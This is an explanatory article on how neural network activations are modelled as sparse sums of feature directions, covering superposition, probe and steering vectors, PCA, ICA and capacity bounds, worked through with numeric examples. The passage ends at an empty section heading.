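# How neural networks represent inputs as combinations of stored features, and how the combinations are found

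## Activations as weighted sums of features

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. It turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing lists of numbers layer by layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, but nobody specifies what the intermediate lists should mean. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an influential account of these lists, each one is a weighted sum of fixed patterns, and each pattern stands for a property of the input, such as whether a text mentions a cat or contains a question.

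Use of the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" grew from 11 new papers in 2023 to 447 in 2025, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every property a network uses has its own linear direction, from a weak version, in which some do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for current language models, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some properties well.

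### Vectors, neurons and the residual stream

A vector is a list of numbers, and a vector with d entries can be drawn as an arrow in d-dimensional space. The vector (3, 4) is an arrow on a sheet of paper that goes three units across and four up. The basic way to compare two vectors is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The inner product of (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. For (3, 4) and (−0.8, 0.6) it is zero, because the two arrows are at right angles. When one vector has length one, as (0.6, 0.8) does, the inner product measures how far the other arrow reaches in the direction of that vector.

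An activation vector is the list of numbers a network holds at one layer while it processes an input. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and keep a separate vector for each token position. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector.

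Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward layer, whose hidden units are called neurons. The units of a vision network are also called neurons. A neuron takes the inner product of the incoming vector with its own weights and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In an early layer of a vision network, a neuron may respond whenever a curve of a certain orientation appears in one part of the image.

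There is more reason to look for meaning in individual neurons than in individual entries of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment on word vectors. If we apply a reversible linear transformation to the vectors and undo it in the weights that read them, the network computes exactly what it did before, even though the entries have changed. Any direction in the space might therefore carry the information, and there is no particular reason to expect a single entry to mean something. Neurons are different because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so transforming them in the same way would generally change what the network computes.

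### The equation and an example

Write x for an activation vector. The model is then

x = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zm·dm

Each d is a feature direction, a vector of length one with as many entries as x. Each z is a coefficient, a single number giving the strength of one feature in the present input. The m directions together form the dictionary, D, and the list of coefficients is the code, z. The sum can then be written as x ≈ Dz, which is approximate because real activations leave a remainder. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and a network may need many layers to detect that a text is about tennis.

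Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate the model with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A good representation of it should reveal that the text concerns tennis, that it names Novak Djokovic and Rafael Nadal, that the match was a final, that it took place in England and that the win was decisive. On the model, the activation is roughly

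x ≈ z(tennis)·d(tennis) + z(Djokovic)·d(Djokovic) + z(Nadal)·d(Nadal) + z(final)·d(final) + z(England)·d(England) + z(decisive win)·d(decisive win)

The dictionary also contains directions for cats and algebraic geometry, but their coefficients are zero. A code like this, with few nonzero coefficients, is called sparse.

Peng and colleagues worked with two embedding models, networks that turn a whole text into a single vector, in this case one of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. The largest dictionaries they fitted hold 131,072 directions and allow at most 128 nonzero coefficients per text, about one in a thousand. The researchers chose both limits, so these figures don't measure how many features the networks contain. They compare the dictionary to a language, which has an enormous number of words but needs only a few to describe any one situation.

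### What it means to store a feature

Training sets the weights, which determine the direction a layer writes when it detects tennis. After training, that direction is the same for every input, while the coefficients change from one input to the next. In this sense, the network still stores a tennis feature when it processes a recipe.

The contrast is easiest to see at the input of a language model, where a table stores one vector per token. The table for Qwen 3.5 2B, a small model, has 248,320 rows (Liu and Han, 2026, *ICA Lens*). The row for "bank" is the same in every sentence. Liu and Han wrote a paragraph that uses "bank" four times, twice in the financial sense and twice for the side of a river, and followed each occurrence through the layers of GPT-2 Small. They described each vector using independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the distribution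 of activations is far from a bell curve.

In the embedding table, all four occurrences of "bank" had the same leading components, including one for banks and mortgages and one for rooms or places. Deeper in the network, the bank where the character queued gained components for finance and organisations, while the grassy bank gained components for water, places and bodily posture. The last occurrence was also a river bank, but it kept its financial components because the model processes text from left to right and the words that would have clarified the meaning came later in the sentence.

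Middle layers have no such table of features, so researchers must infer the feature directions from activations, and they may find only a small fraction of them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a dictionary of 13 million features that included some San Francisco neighbourhoods. The Claude model it came from could answer questions about individual coffee shops and street intersections in the city, which suggested that the model had at least a hundred times more features.

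### One unit per concept, or many

The simplest way for a network to represent concepts would be to give each its own neuron. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, calls this the "local representation" hypothesis and observes that some neurons fit it while many others have no clear single meaning. The alternative is a distributed code, in which a pattern across many units represents the concept. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe to show that the term "distributed" covers two quite different arrangements. The example has sixteen objects, made from four shapes in four colours, and units that are either on or off.

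| Code | Units needed | Units on for a red triangle | Two objects shown together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per object | 16 | 1 | No confusion |
| One unit per colour and one per shape | 8 | 2 | Red triangle with blue square looks like blue triangle with red square |
| A binary number for each object | 4 | 0 to 4, depending on the number assigned | The patterns can merge into that of another object |

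The eight-unit code saves units through composition, breaking objects into parts that vary independently. Anything the network learns about red then applies to every red shape. The four-unit code saves units by packing unrelated patterns into the same space, which causes collisions and makes the patterns hard to read. Olah argues that the two strategies compete for the same space, and that a network can mix them when few features occur together. In one of Thorpe's mixed codes, green has no unit of its own and is represented by two units switched on together. Green is then a direction across units, as the sum-of-features model supposes.

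### Four claims in one

The term "linear features" often covers four claims, any one of which can be false while the others are true: activations are sums of directions, only a few directions are active at once, there are more directions than dimensions, and the directions mean something to people.

The claim that activations are weighted sums is nearly empty on its own, because every two-dimensional vector is a sum of multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), whatever it represents. The claim has more content if each feature must keep the same direction in every combination. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From superposition to sparse codes* by showing a vision network pictures of an elephant, of a pink ball, and of the two together. The activation vectors for the separate pictures added up to roughly the vector for the joint one. Over ten such examples, the match was clearly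 better than a baseline (p < 0.00001), whereas adding the raw pixels did no better than the baseline (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples are few, but the effect is what we would expect if the claim is true.

Thorpe's four-unit code shows that additivity can fail even when a code has more patterns than units, each object needs just one pattern, and every pattern has an obvious meaning. Suppose units 1 and 2 together stand for a red triangle, and units 2 and 3 for a blue square. When both objects appear, units 1, 2 and 3 turn on. In a true sum, unit 2 would have a value of two, but an on/off unit cannot exceed one. The resulting pattern also already stands for a different object.

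Sparsity fails when an input involves most features at once. Elhage and colleagues mention visual neurons that respond to fineness of detail. White noise contains detail at every scale, so every such feature is present. The activation is still a weighted sum of feature directions, and each direction keeps its meaning. But if there are more directions than dimensions, there is little hope of working out which ones went into the sum.

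A network could also represent each input as a sum of a few meaningful features without using more feature directions than it has dimensions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that neurons in such a network might still respond to unrelated things if the feature directions don't align with individual neurons. A neuron with several meanings is therefore not proof of superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions or neurons.

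Elhage and colleagues deliberately allow for features that people do not understand. A program that predicts how proteins fold, for example, may rely on a chemical structure no chemist has named. Interpretable directions are also poor evidence that a space holds more features than it has dimensions. ICA returns no more directions than there are dimensions, yet Liu and Han could put a usable label on 142 of 150 components drawn at random from three models. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) raises the same doubt about the interpretable features that larger dictionaries yield.

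The four are less independent in a trained network than they are in logic. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to hold five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest, but when each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats it as a separate and stronger hypothesis that a simple inner product can read the coefficients back out of the sum.

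### Word vectors and sparse codes in the brain

The idea that directions carry meaning became famous through word vectors, which a small network learns by predicting words from their neighbours. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, reported that the vector for King, minus Man, plus Woman, is very close to Queen. Treating each vector as a sum of features explains this result. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) gives each word two attributes with values of plus or minus one, which can be read as royal and female. Man is (−1, −1), Woman (−1, 1), King (1, −1) and Queen (1, 1). Subtracting Man from King leaves only the royal attribute, (2, 0), and adding Woman gives (1, 1), which is Queen. Some examples needed only addition. *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020)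 recounts that adding the vectors for Germany and capital gave a vector near Berlin.

The evidence that word vectors can solve analogies has always been mixed. The 2013 vectors correctly answered almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogy questions. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) also made the search for an answer easier by excluding the words in the question, so King could not be returned as the answer to a question that contained it. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy tests of this kind but under 30% on a larger and more varied one. The vectors for king and queen can also differ in more than gender. In the token table of Qwen 3.5 2B, Liu and Han found that the two words share a "Royal" component but also have components for the letters K and Q. They also found a prominent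 female component in queen, with no male counterpart among the leading components of king.

Neuroscience arrived at sparse codes by a different argument, which *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) bases on how many items N neurons can represent. If each item has its own neuron, the limit is N. If every neuron takes part in every pattern, on/off neurons can represent up to 2 to the power N items, but patterns present at the same time interfere, and identifying an item requires reading the whole population. Activating a small fraction of the neurons for each item is a compromise that gives large capacity with much less interference. Recordings are consistent with this idea, since experimenters have trouble finding any stimulus that excites a given neuron in the sensory cortex. In this literature, "sparse" usually means that few neurons are active, whereas in the sum-of-features model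 it means that few entries of z are nonzero, even though every entry of x may be nonzero.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in 1996 that a computer can learn such a code from photographs. Their formulation includes both tasks that the equation x ≈ Dz poses. One is to find the code when the dictionary is known. With a dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (3, 4) equals both 3·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1) and 5·(0.6, 0.8). The second code is sparser. Every point has more than one exact code when the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it spans the space with more vectors than dimensions. A basis has only as many vectors as dimensions, so it gives each point exactly one code. The harder task is to find the dictionary itself from the activations alone.

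## Reading features by projection, and where linear decomposition stops

When the dictionary is known, how hard it is to find an activation's code depends on the number of feature directions and the angles between them. Two dimensions and a single activation vector, x = (2.2, 1.6), are enough to show each case.

### When one inner product is enough

The easiest dictionary is an orthonormal basis, whose vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. Let d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and x = (2.2, 1.6), and write ⟨x, d⟩ for the inner product of x and d. Then ⟨x, d1⟩ = 2.2 and ⟨x, d2⟩ = 1.6, which are the coefficients in x = 2.2·d1 + 1.6·d2.

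This works for any orthonormal basis, because the inner product with a sum is the sum of the inner products. If x = z1·d1 + z2·d2, then

⟨x, d1⟩ = z1⟨d1, d1⟩ + z2⟨d2, d1⟩ = z1 × 1 + z2 × 0 = z1

The vector 2.2·d1 is the orthogonal projection of x onto the line through d1 (the point on that line nearest to x). When the directions are perpendicular, the projections of x onto their lines add up to x.

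Now suppose the network's two feature directions are d1 = (1, 0) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8), and that it formed x as 1·d1 + 2·d3. The activation is again (2.2, 1.6), but the right code is now 1 and 2. The inner products of x with d1 and d3 are 2.2 and 2.6, and both are wrong. The inner product of d1 and d3 is 0.6, so each reading includes 0.6 times the strength of the other feature: 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2, and 2 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.6. This error, in which other active features distort the reading of one feature, is called interference. Adding the two projections gives (3.76, 2.08), which overshoots x because it counts the overlap between the directions twice.

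### Probe vectors

We can find the right coefficients by writing out one equation for each entry of x:

z1 + 0.6·z3 = 2.2
0.8·z3 = 1.6

The second equation gives z3 = 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. Substituting this into the first gives z1 = 2.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 1. The multipliers 1.25 and 0.75 depend only on the dictionary, so for any activation x, z1 is the inner product of x with the probe vector b1 = (1, −0.75), and z3 is its inner product with b3 = (0, 1.25). In matrix terms, D has the rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), and the probe vectors are the rows of its inverse, the matrix that undoes multiplication by D.

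The probe b1 works because its inner product with d1 is one and its inner product with d3 is zero. Garg and colleagues give a similar example, in which the directions for a cat feature and a happiness feature overlap. The cat probe is perpendicular to the happiness direction, so a happy text doesn't change the cat reading. When a feature is present, the network adds the feature's direction to the activation, and we take the activation's inner product with the probe vector to find out how much it added. The probe also depends on the other directions in the dictionary. Replacing d2 with d3 changed the right probe for feature 1 from (1, 0) to (1, −0.75), although d1 stayed the same.

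Probes that remove interference can also magnify random noise in the activation. Both probes here have length 1.25, so they can magnify it by a quarter. If the inner product of the two directions were 0.99 instead of 0.6, the probes would be about seven times as long as the directions, and even a small amount of noise could make the reading unreliable.

Garg and colleagues use long vectors to construct dictionaries in which all the feature directions point almost the same way and each probe is almost perpendicular to its own feature's direction, yet the probes still read sparse codes accurately. They start from nearly perpendicular vectors, then add one large vector to every feature direction and a second large vector to every probe. These two added vectors are almost perpendicular to each other and to the original vectors, so they barely affect any reading. If all directions and probes must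 have a length close to one, each probe has to nearly coincide with its feature's direction.

The distinction matters for sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to compute sparse codes. They use one set of weights to read features and another to write them, and researchers have disagreed about which set contains the "true" feature vectors. Garg and colleagues point out that a feature can have both a probe vector and a representation vector, and that the two need not be the same.

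### Detecting a feature and changing it

Mixing up the two vectors does the most harm in steering, where researchers add a vector to a network's activations to try to change its behaviour. Adding d1 to x raises feature 1 by 1 and leaves feature 3 unchanged. Adding the probe b1 instead raises feature 1 by 1.56 and lowers feature 3 by 0.94.

Neuroscientists had already met this problem in brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. The first picks up a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best probe is (1, −1). The two weights are equal in size even though the second channel contains no brain signal, so a surgeon who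 read them as a map of the signal's source could operate in the wrong place.

Training a classifier on labelled examples gives a researcher a probe, but not the rest of the dictionary needed to work out the feature direction. Haufe and colleagues show how to recover the direction from the probe using the data's covariance matrix, which records how each pair of entries varies together. For a single feature, multiplying the probe by this matrix gives the direction, up to scale. If the two coefficients in our example are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one, the covariance matrix has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and multiplying it by b1 gives (1, 0), which is d1. Another option is to fit a model that predicts activations from known properties of the input. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls this an encoding probe, as opposed to the more common decoding probe, and notes that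 the method is already widely used in neuroscience.

The two vectors also differ in language models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied three models from different families, using true and false answers to questions and positive and negative reviews. Their directions ranged from the difference between the average activations of the two classes to a version of that difference adjusted for how activations vary within each class. The unadjusted difference estimates the feature direction if the classes are otherwise alike. The adjustment tilts it away from sources of interference, as b1 tilts away from d3.

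The best probes were well towards the adjusted end. They ranked a random example with the property above one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the plain difference of averages. Steering worked best closer to the plain difference. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe shifted the models' answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the plain difference, when both disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally.

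The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the plain difference, and a direction between the two steered 27–56% better. When Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts they used for probing and steering, that advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. But the best probe and the best steering direction still differed in every model for both properties, as we would expect if they estimate different vectors.

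### Three directions in two dimensions

Now put d2 = (0, 1) back, so that the dictionary contains d1, d2 and d3. The equations for x become

z1 + 0.6·z3 = 2.2
z2 + 0.8·z3 = 1.6

With three unknowns and two equations, we can choose any value for z3 and solve for the other two. Every code of the form (2.2 − 0.6t, 1.6 − 0.8t, t) reproduces x exactly. Four of them are worth comparing:

| Code (z1, z2, z3) | Features switched on | Squared length of the code |
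|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2) | 2 | 5.00 |
| (2.2, 1.6, 0) | 2 | 7.40 |
| (0, −1.33, 3.67) | 2 | 15.22 |
| (1.42, 0.56, 1.30) | 3 | 4.02 |

The last row comes from the pseudoinverse, the standard substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. Among all the exact codes, it returns the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Minimising (2.2 − 0.6t)² + (1.6 − 0.8t)² + t² gives t = 1.3. The network used two features, but this code uses three. Squaring penalises one large coefficient more heavily than several moderate ones, so the pseudoinverse tends to spread the activation over every direction that overlaps with it.

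The pseudoinverse is a fixed linear map with its own probe vectors, which here are (0.82, −0.24), (−0.24, 0.68) and (0.30, 0.40). If only feature 2 is active, at strength one, the readings are −0.24, 0.68 and 0.40. The reading for feature 2 is too weak, and the other two features have nonzero readings although they are inactive. When the dictionary spans the space, the average reading of a feature that is active alone at strength one is the number of dimensions divided by the number of directions, here two thirds, so the readings get weaker as the dictionary grows. With 3,072 dimensions and 131,072 directions, the size of the largest dictionaries that Peng and colleagues fitted, the average would be 2.3%. Scaling up the readings could restore the right strength, but it would also magnify the interference.

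No choice of probes can fix this. A probe for feature 3 would have to give zero for d1, zero for d2 and one for d3. But d3 = 0.6·d1 + 0.8·d2, so any probe that gives zero for d1 and d2 also gives zero for d3. The same problem arises in any number of dimensions d when the number of features m is larger than d. If we stack the m probes as the rows of a matrix B, perfect reading requires BD to be the identity matrix, which leaves every code unchanged. The outputs of the identity can vary in m independent ways. But D first reduces the code to d numbers, so the outputs of BD can vary in at most d independent ways.

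This argument rules out linear reading even if only one feature is active at a time. A nonlinear rule would work in that case, since it could check which of the three lines x lies on. When two features can be active, nonlinear rules fail too in our example, because (1, 0, 2) and (2.2, 1.6, 0) produce the same activation and no rule can return both. Preferring sparse codes doesn't single out one code here, because three different codes use just two directions each. In higher dimensions, sparsity can be enough to single out one code, and pursuit algorithms search for it separately for each activation. Linear reading can still be a useful approximation if few features are active and the interference between them is small.

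### Principal component analysis

Researchers usually have to find the directions as well as the coefficients. The oldest methods are linear, and the best known is principal component analysis (PCA), which dates from the early twentieth century. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) describes it as a search for the directions in which a dataset varies most. After we subtract the average from every data point, the first principal direction is the one along which the points are most spread out. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on, up to d directions.

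Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the same result by splitting a table of numbers into three matrices. If each row of the table is an activation vector with the average subtracted, these matrices contain the principal directions and the spread along each. SVD can also factorise tables that don't contain activations.

PCA needs no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. Its directions are unique except for their signs, because they must be perpendicular and ordered by variance. If two directions have exactly the same variance, any perpendicular pair in the same plane is equally valid.

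These rules have little to do with how a network stores features. For the earlier two-feature dictionary of d1 and d3, again with uncorrelated coefficients of variance one, PCA returns (0.89, 0.45), with 80% of the variance, and (0.45, −0.89), with the remaining 20%. The first is halfway between the two feature directions and the second is perpendicular to the first, so neither is a feature.

The first principal direction also depends on the dataset. If we collect texts in which feature 3 varies twice as widely, it moves to (0.70, 0.72), even though the network hasn't changed. Rescaling some of the measurements moves it as well, so Jolliffe and Cadima recommend standardising variables that have different units.

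PCA is best at compression. No other q directions reconstruct the data with a smaller total squared error than its first q. Jolliffe and Cadima apply it to nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth, mostly from an early mammal called *Kuehneotherium*. The first two directions account for over 95% of the variation. One is roughly the overall size of a tooth, and the other contrasts its length with its height and width. A plot of the teeth along these two directions shows a compact cluster, thought to belong to *Kuehneotherium*, separate from a looser group that probably came from a related animal.

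PCA works well on the teeth because the same two directions describe all of them. A sparse code also uses few directions for each input, but these can differ from one input to the next. If a network had 3,072 perpendicular features, all uncorrelated and with equal variance, PCA would rank no direction above any other, even if each text used only five of the features.

Word vectors show how a compressed description can keep information without making it easy to read. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues compared SVD with a sparse method that allowed only positive coefficients. The two methods predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, but on a test of whether people could make sense of individual dimensions, the sparse method scored 92% and SVD 46%.

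### Independent component analysis

ICA, which Liu and Han used to follow the word "bank" through GPT-2 Small, is better for recovering the original signals from a mixture. In a standard example, several microphones each record a different blend of the same voices, and the task is to separate the voices. ICA uses the same equation as the sum-of-features model, x = Dz, but the coefficients are called sources and the dictionary is called a mixing matrix.

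*Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) lists three standard assumptions: the sources are statistically independent, they are non-Gaussian (they don't follow a bell curve), and there are as many of them as there are dimensions. Under these conditions, the data determine both D and z, except for the order, sign and scale of the sources. The feature directions don't have to be perpendicular.

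Independence is stronger than the lack of correlation that PCA provides. Hyvärinen gives the example of data that fall with equal probability on (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1). The two entries are uncorrelated but not independent, because if the first is −1, the second must be zero.

Most ICA algorithms work in two steps, which we can follow with d1 and d3. The first step, whitening, rescales the data so that it is equally spread out in every direction. One way to do this is to run PCA and divide the coordinate along each principal direction by its standard deviation. In the new coordinates, d1 becomes (0.71, 0.71) and d3 becomes (0.71, −0.71), so they are now perpendicular. The second step is to find the right rotation. Correlations can't identify it, because the whitened data stay uncorrelated under any rotation.

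The second step is to find the axes along which the data are least like a bell curve. A mixture of independent sources is generally closer to a bell curve than the sources themselves, so the least bell-shaped axes are likely to be the original ones. Sparse coefficients suit this method because they are usually zero and occasionally large, which is very far from a bell curve. Once ICA has found d1 and d3, inverting the matrix gives the probes b1 and b3, and each feature can again be read with one inner product.

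If the sources are Gaussian (bell-curved), the second step cannot find the right rotation, because the whitened data form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) states the classical result that, with as many sources as dimensions, the mixing matrix can be recovered if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. PCA can still compress purely Gaussian data, but neither PCA nor ICA can identify the directions that produced it.

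Features of text are not independent, since a mention of Djokovic makes tennis much more likely. But Hyvärinen reports that ICA often estimates components well even when they are far from independent. A bigger practical problem is that most ICA algorithms start from a random guess and improve it step by step, with no guarantee of reaching the best solution. Hyvärinen suggests running them from several starting points, or on separate datasets, and trusting the components that recur. For language models, Liu and Han found that ICA lacked the kind of stable fitting procedure that sparse autoencoders already had, so they built one.

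Researchers have also extended ICA to dictionaries with more directions than dimensions. Wang and Seigal note that if no source is Gaussian, the data determine a dictionary with any number of directions, as long as no two lie on the same line. If one source is Gaussian, a typical dictionary can still be recovered with up to d(d − 1)/2 directions, or about 4.7 million in 3,072 dimensions. Our three directions in two dimensions are too many in that case.

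These results assume unlimited data, and they apply only to the dictionary. Wang and Seigal point out that with more sources than dimensions, we can no longer recover the sources themselves, because D has no inverse to turn activations back into codes. Even if ICA gave us d1, d2 and d3 perfectly, (2.2, 1.6) would still have infinitely many exact codes.

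## How more features than dimensions can share one space

When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, no set of probes can read every code exactly. The errors are large in two dimensions but shrink as dimensions are added, because a high-dimensional space has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network could use these directions to store far more features than it has dimensions and tolerate the small errors in reading them, if only a few features are active at a time.

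*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition under which overlapping directions count as superposition only if a single decoder (a rule that turns activations back into codes) can recover the strength of every feature to within a chosen tolerance.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

Suppose we make a direction by tossing a coin for each of its d entries, writing 1/√d for heads and −1/√d for tails. The resulting vector has length one. The inner product of two such vectors is a sum of d terms, each equally likely to be 1/d or −1/d, so most of the terms cancel. The sum is zero on average and typically about 1/√d in size. In 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, which corresponds to an angle of 89.4 degrees.

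Much larger overlaps are very rare. Garg and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms, to show that the inner product of two of these vectors exceeds μ in absolute value with probability at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). Since m vectors form about m²/2 pairs, the chance that any pair exceeds μ is at most m²·exp(−dμ²/2). In 10,000 dimensions, we could draw seven billion vectors and have a 99% chance that no two overlap by more than 0.1. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

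Choosing the directions carefully can reduce the largest overlap, but not below the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review. For a million directions in 10,000 dimensions, the bound implies that at least one pair must overlap by 0.00995 or more, which is almost exactly the typical overlap between random vectors.

Suppose twenty features are active at strength 1, and we read another, inactive feature by taking the inner product with its direction. The right answer is zero, but the reading is the sum of its overlaps with the twenty active features. If each overlap were 0.01 in size and all had the same sign, the error would be 0.2. If the signs are random, the overlaps mostly cancel, and the typical error is √20 × 0.01, or about 0.045. An active feature would read as 1, give or take a similar error, so the two would be easy to tell apart.

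Some combinations are much worse, because some pairs overlap by more than 0.01. In a random dictionary of a million directions, the twenty largest positive overlaps with a given probe average about 0.043. If those twenty features are the active ones, their overlaps add up to an error of nearly 0.9, and the feature the probe reads appears to be present when it is inactive. The number of dimensions a network needs depends heavily on whether it must handle such combinations.

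### A small network that learns to share dimensions

The existence of these directions doesn't show that a trained network would use them. Researchers had speculated about superposition before 2022, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration in a neural network, so they built networks small enough to inspect completely.

The input to each network is a made-up code z. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the code into a shorter activation vector, x = Dz, and then tries to reconstruct it:

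reconstruction = ReLU(Dᵀx + b)

Here Dᵀ is the dictionary with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature by taking the inner product of x with that feature's direction. The bias b adds a constant to each reading, and the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts D and b to reduce the squared error, with more weight on features the researchers labelled important. The directions can have any length in this model, and a length near zero means the network has dropped the feature.

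The network had two dimensions in which to represent five features. When all five were usually present, it stored only two, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

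Without the ReLU, the network kept only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse the features were, much as PCA would. Elhage and colleagues explain this by splitting the linear network's loss into two parts. One part falls when the network represents another feature, and the other is a penalty proportional to the squared inner product of each pair of feature directions. In a linear network, adding a feature beyond the number of dimensions never lowers the first part by more than it raises the penalty.

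The ReLU changes the balance because it removes some interference. Take two features in one dimension, with d1 = 1 and d2 = −1. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, then x = 1 and the readings are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into zero, so both readings are right. The network fails only if both features are active, because they cancel and neither reading is right.

Shi and colleagues calculate when it is worthwhile for two features to share a dimension. Suppose each feature is independently present, at strength 1, with probability p. Giving the whole dimension to one feature and always reading the other as zero has an expected squared error of p. Sharing the dimension has an expected squared error of 2p², because both readings are wrong when the features occur together. If p is 0.1, the errors are 0.1 without sharing and 0.02 with it. Sparsity favours superposition because, as features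 become rarer, the chance of both occurring together falls faster than the chance of either occurring. A linear decoder doesn't benefit from this, because it explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

When the feature directions form a pentagon and one feature is active at strength 1, the readings are 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the two farther ones. The ReLU removes the negative readings but not the positive ones. The trained networks therefore used a slightly negative bias to cut off small positive readings, and lengthened the feature directions to compensate for the resulting loss of signal.

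Elhage and colleagues also found that, with two features in one dimension, gradually changing the features' sparsity and relative importance caused sudden switches between dropping the second feature, having both features share the dimension, and giving it to the second feature alone. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the feature directions formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. The researchers suspected that this geometry was at least partly specific to their model, and thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

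Features in real data are often correlated, which changes the best arrangement. The toy networks tended to assign opposite directions to features that never occurred together, and perpendicular directions to features that always did. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) likewise treats interference as depending on both the angles between features' directions and which features are active together.

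Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure superposition outside toy models. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations, calculated each feature's share of the total feature strength, and used the entropy of those shares to estimate how many features the layer effectively uses. The score is this estimate divided by the number of neurons, so five equally used features in two neurons give a score of 2.5. In toy models, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the known answer. In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, the score was at most about one, probably because the inputs were not sparse, which fits the toy-model account. But the measure can only count features that the autoencoder finds.

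Language models offer a less direct test. Liu and colleagues (2025), as described by Shi and colleagues, reasoned that the squared overlap between random directions averages 1/d, where d is the model's width, so loss from interference should halve when the width doubles. If loss falls as width to the power −a, then a should be 1, and the fit to language models gave 0.91 ± 0.04. This match is suggestive, but other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and some researchers argue that it was misdiagnosed.

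### Storing a feature and reading it back

The toy networks show that a network can learn superposition, but not how much of it is possible. Garg and colleagues argue that this depends on which of two claims people mean when they say that features are linear.

Linear representation is the sum-of-features model, x = Dz. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe whose inner product with x is always within some tolerance ε of the feature's strength. Elhage and colleagues had treated accessibility as a benefit of linear representation, since a neuron in the next layer could select a feature represented this way in a single step. Garg and colleagues calculate how much more linear accessibility requires than linear representation does.

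The table gives the three main bounds on how many dimensions are needed for m features, with values for a million features. The bounds apply to every code with at most k nonzero coefficients, each between −1 and 1. The table uses natural logarithms and leaves out constant factors, so the values show how the requirements grow rather than how wide a real network must be.

| How features are read | Dimensions | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
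|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any method: enough | k·log(m/k) | 61 | 115 | 216 |
| Inner products: necessary | (k²/log k)·log(m/k) | 190 | 500 | 1,445 |
| Inner products: enough | k²·log m | 345 | 1,382 | 5,526 |

Going from five active features to twenty multiplies the first requirement by about 3.5 and the requirements for inner products by 8 to 16. The total number of features matters much less, because it appears only inside a logarithm. For a fixed number of active features, a layer can store exponentially many features with either kind of reading. The lower bound applies only when the tolerance is large enough, which means above 0.2 for twenty active features out of a million.

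### Where the bounds come from

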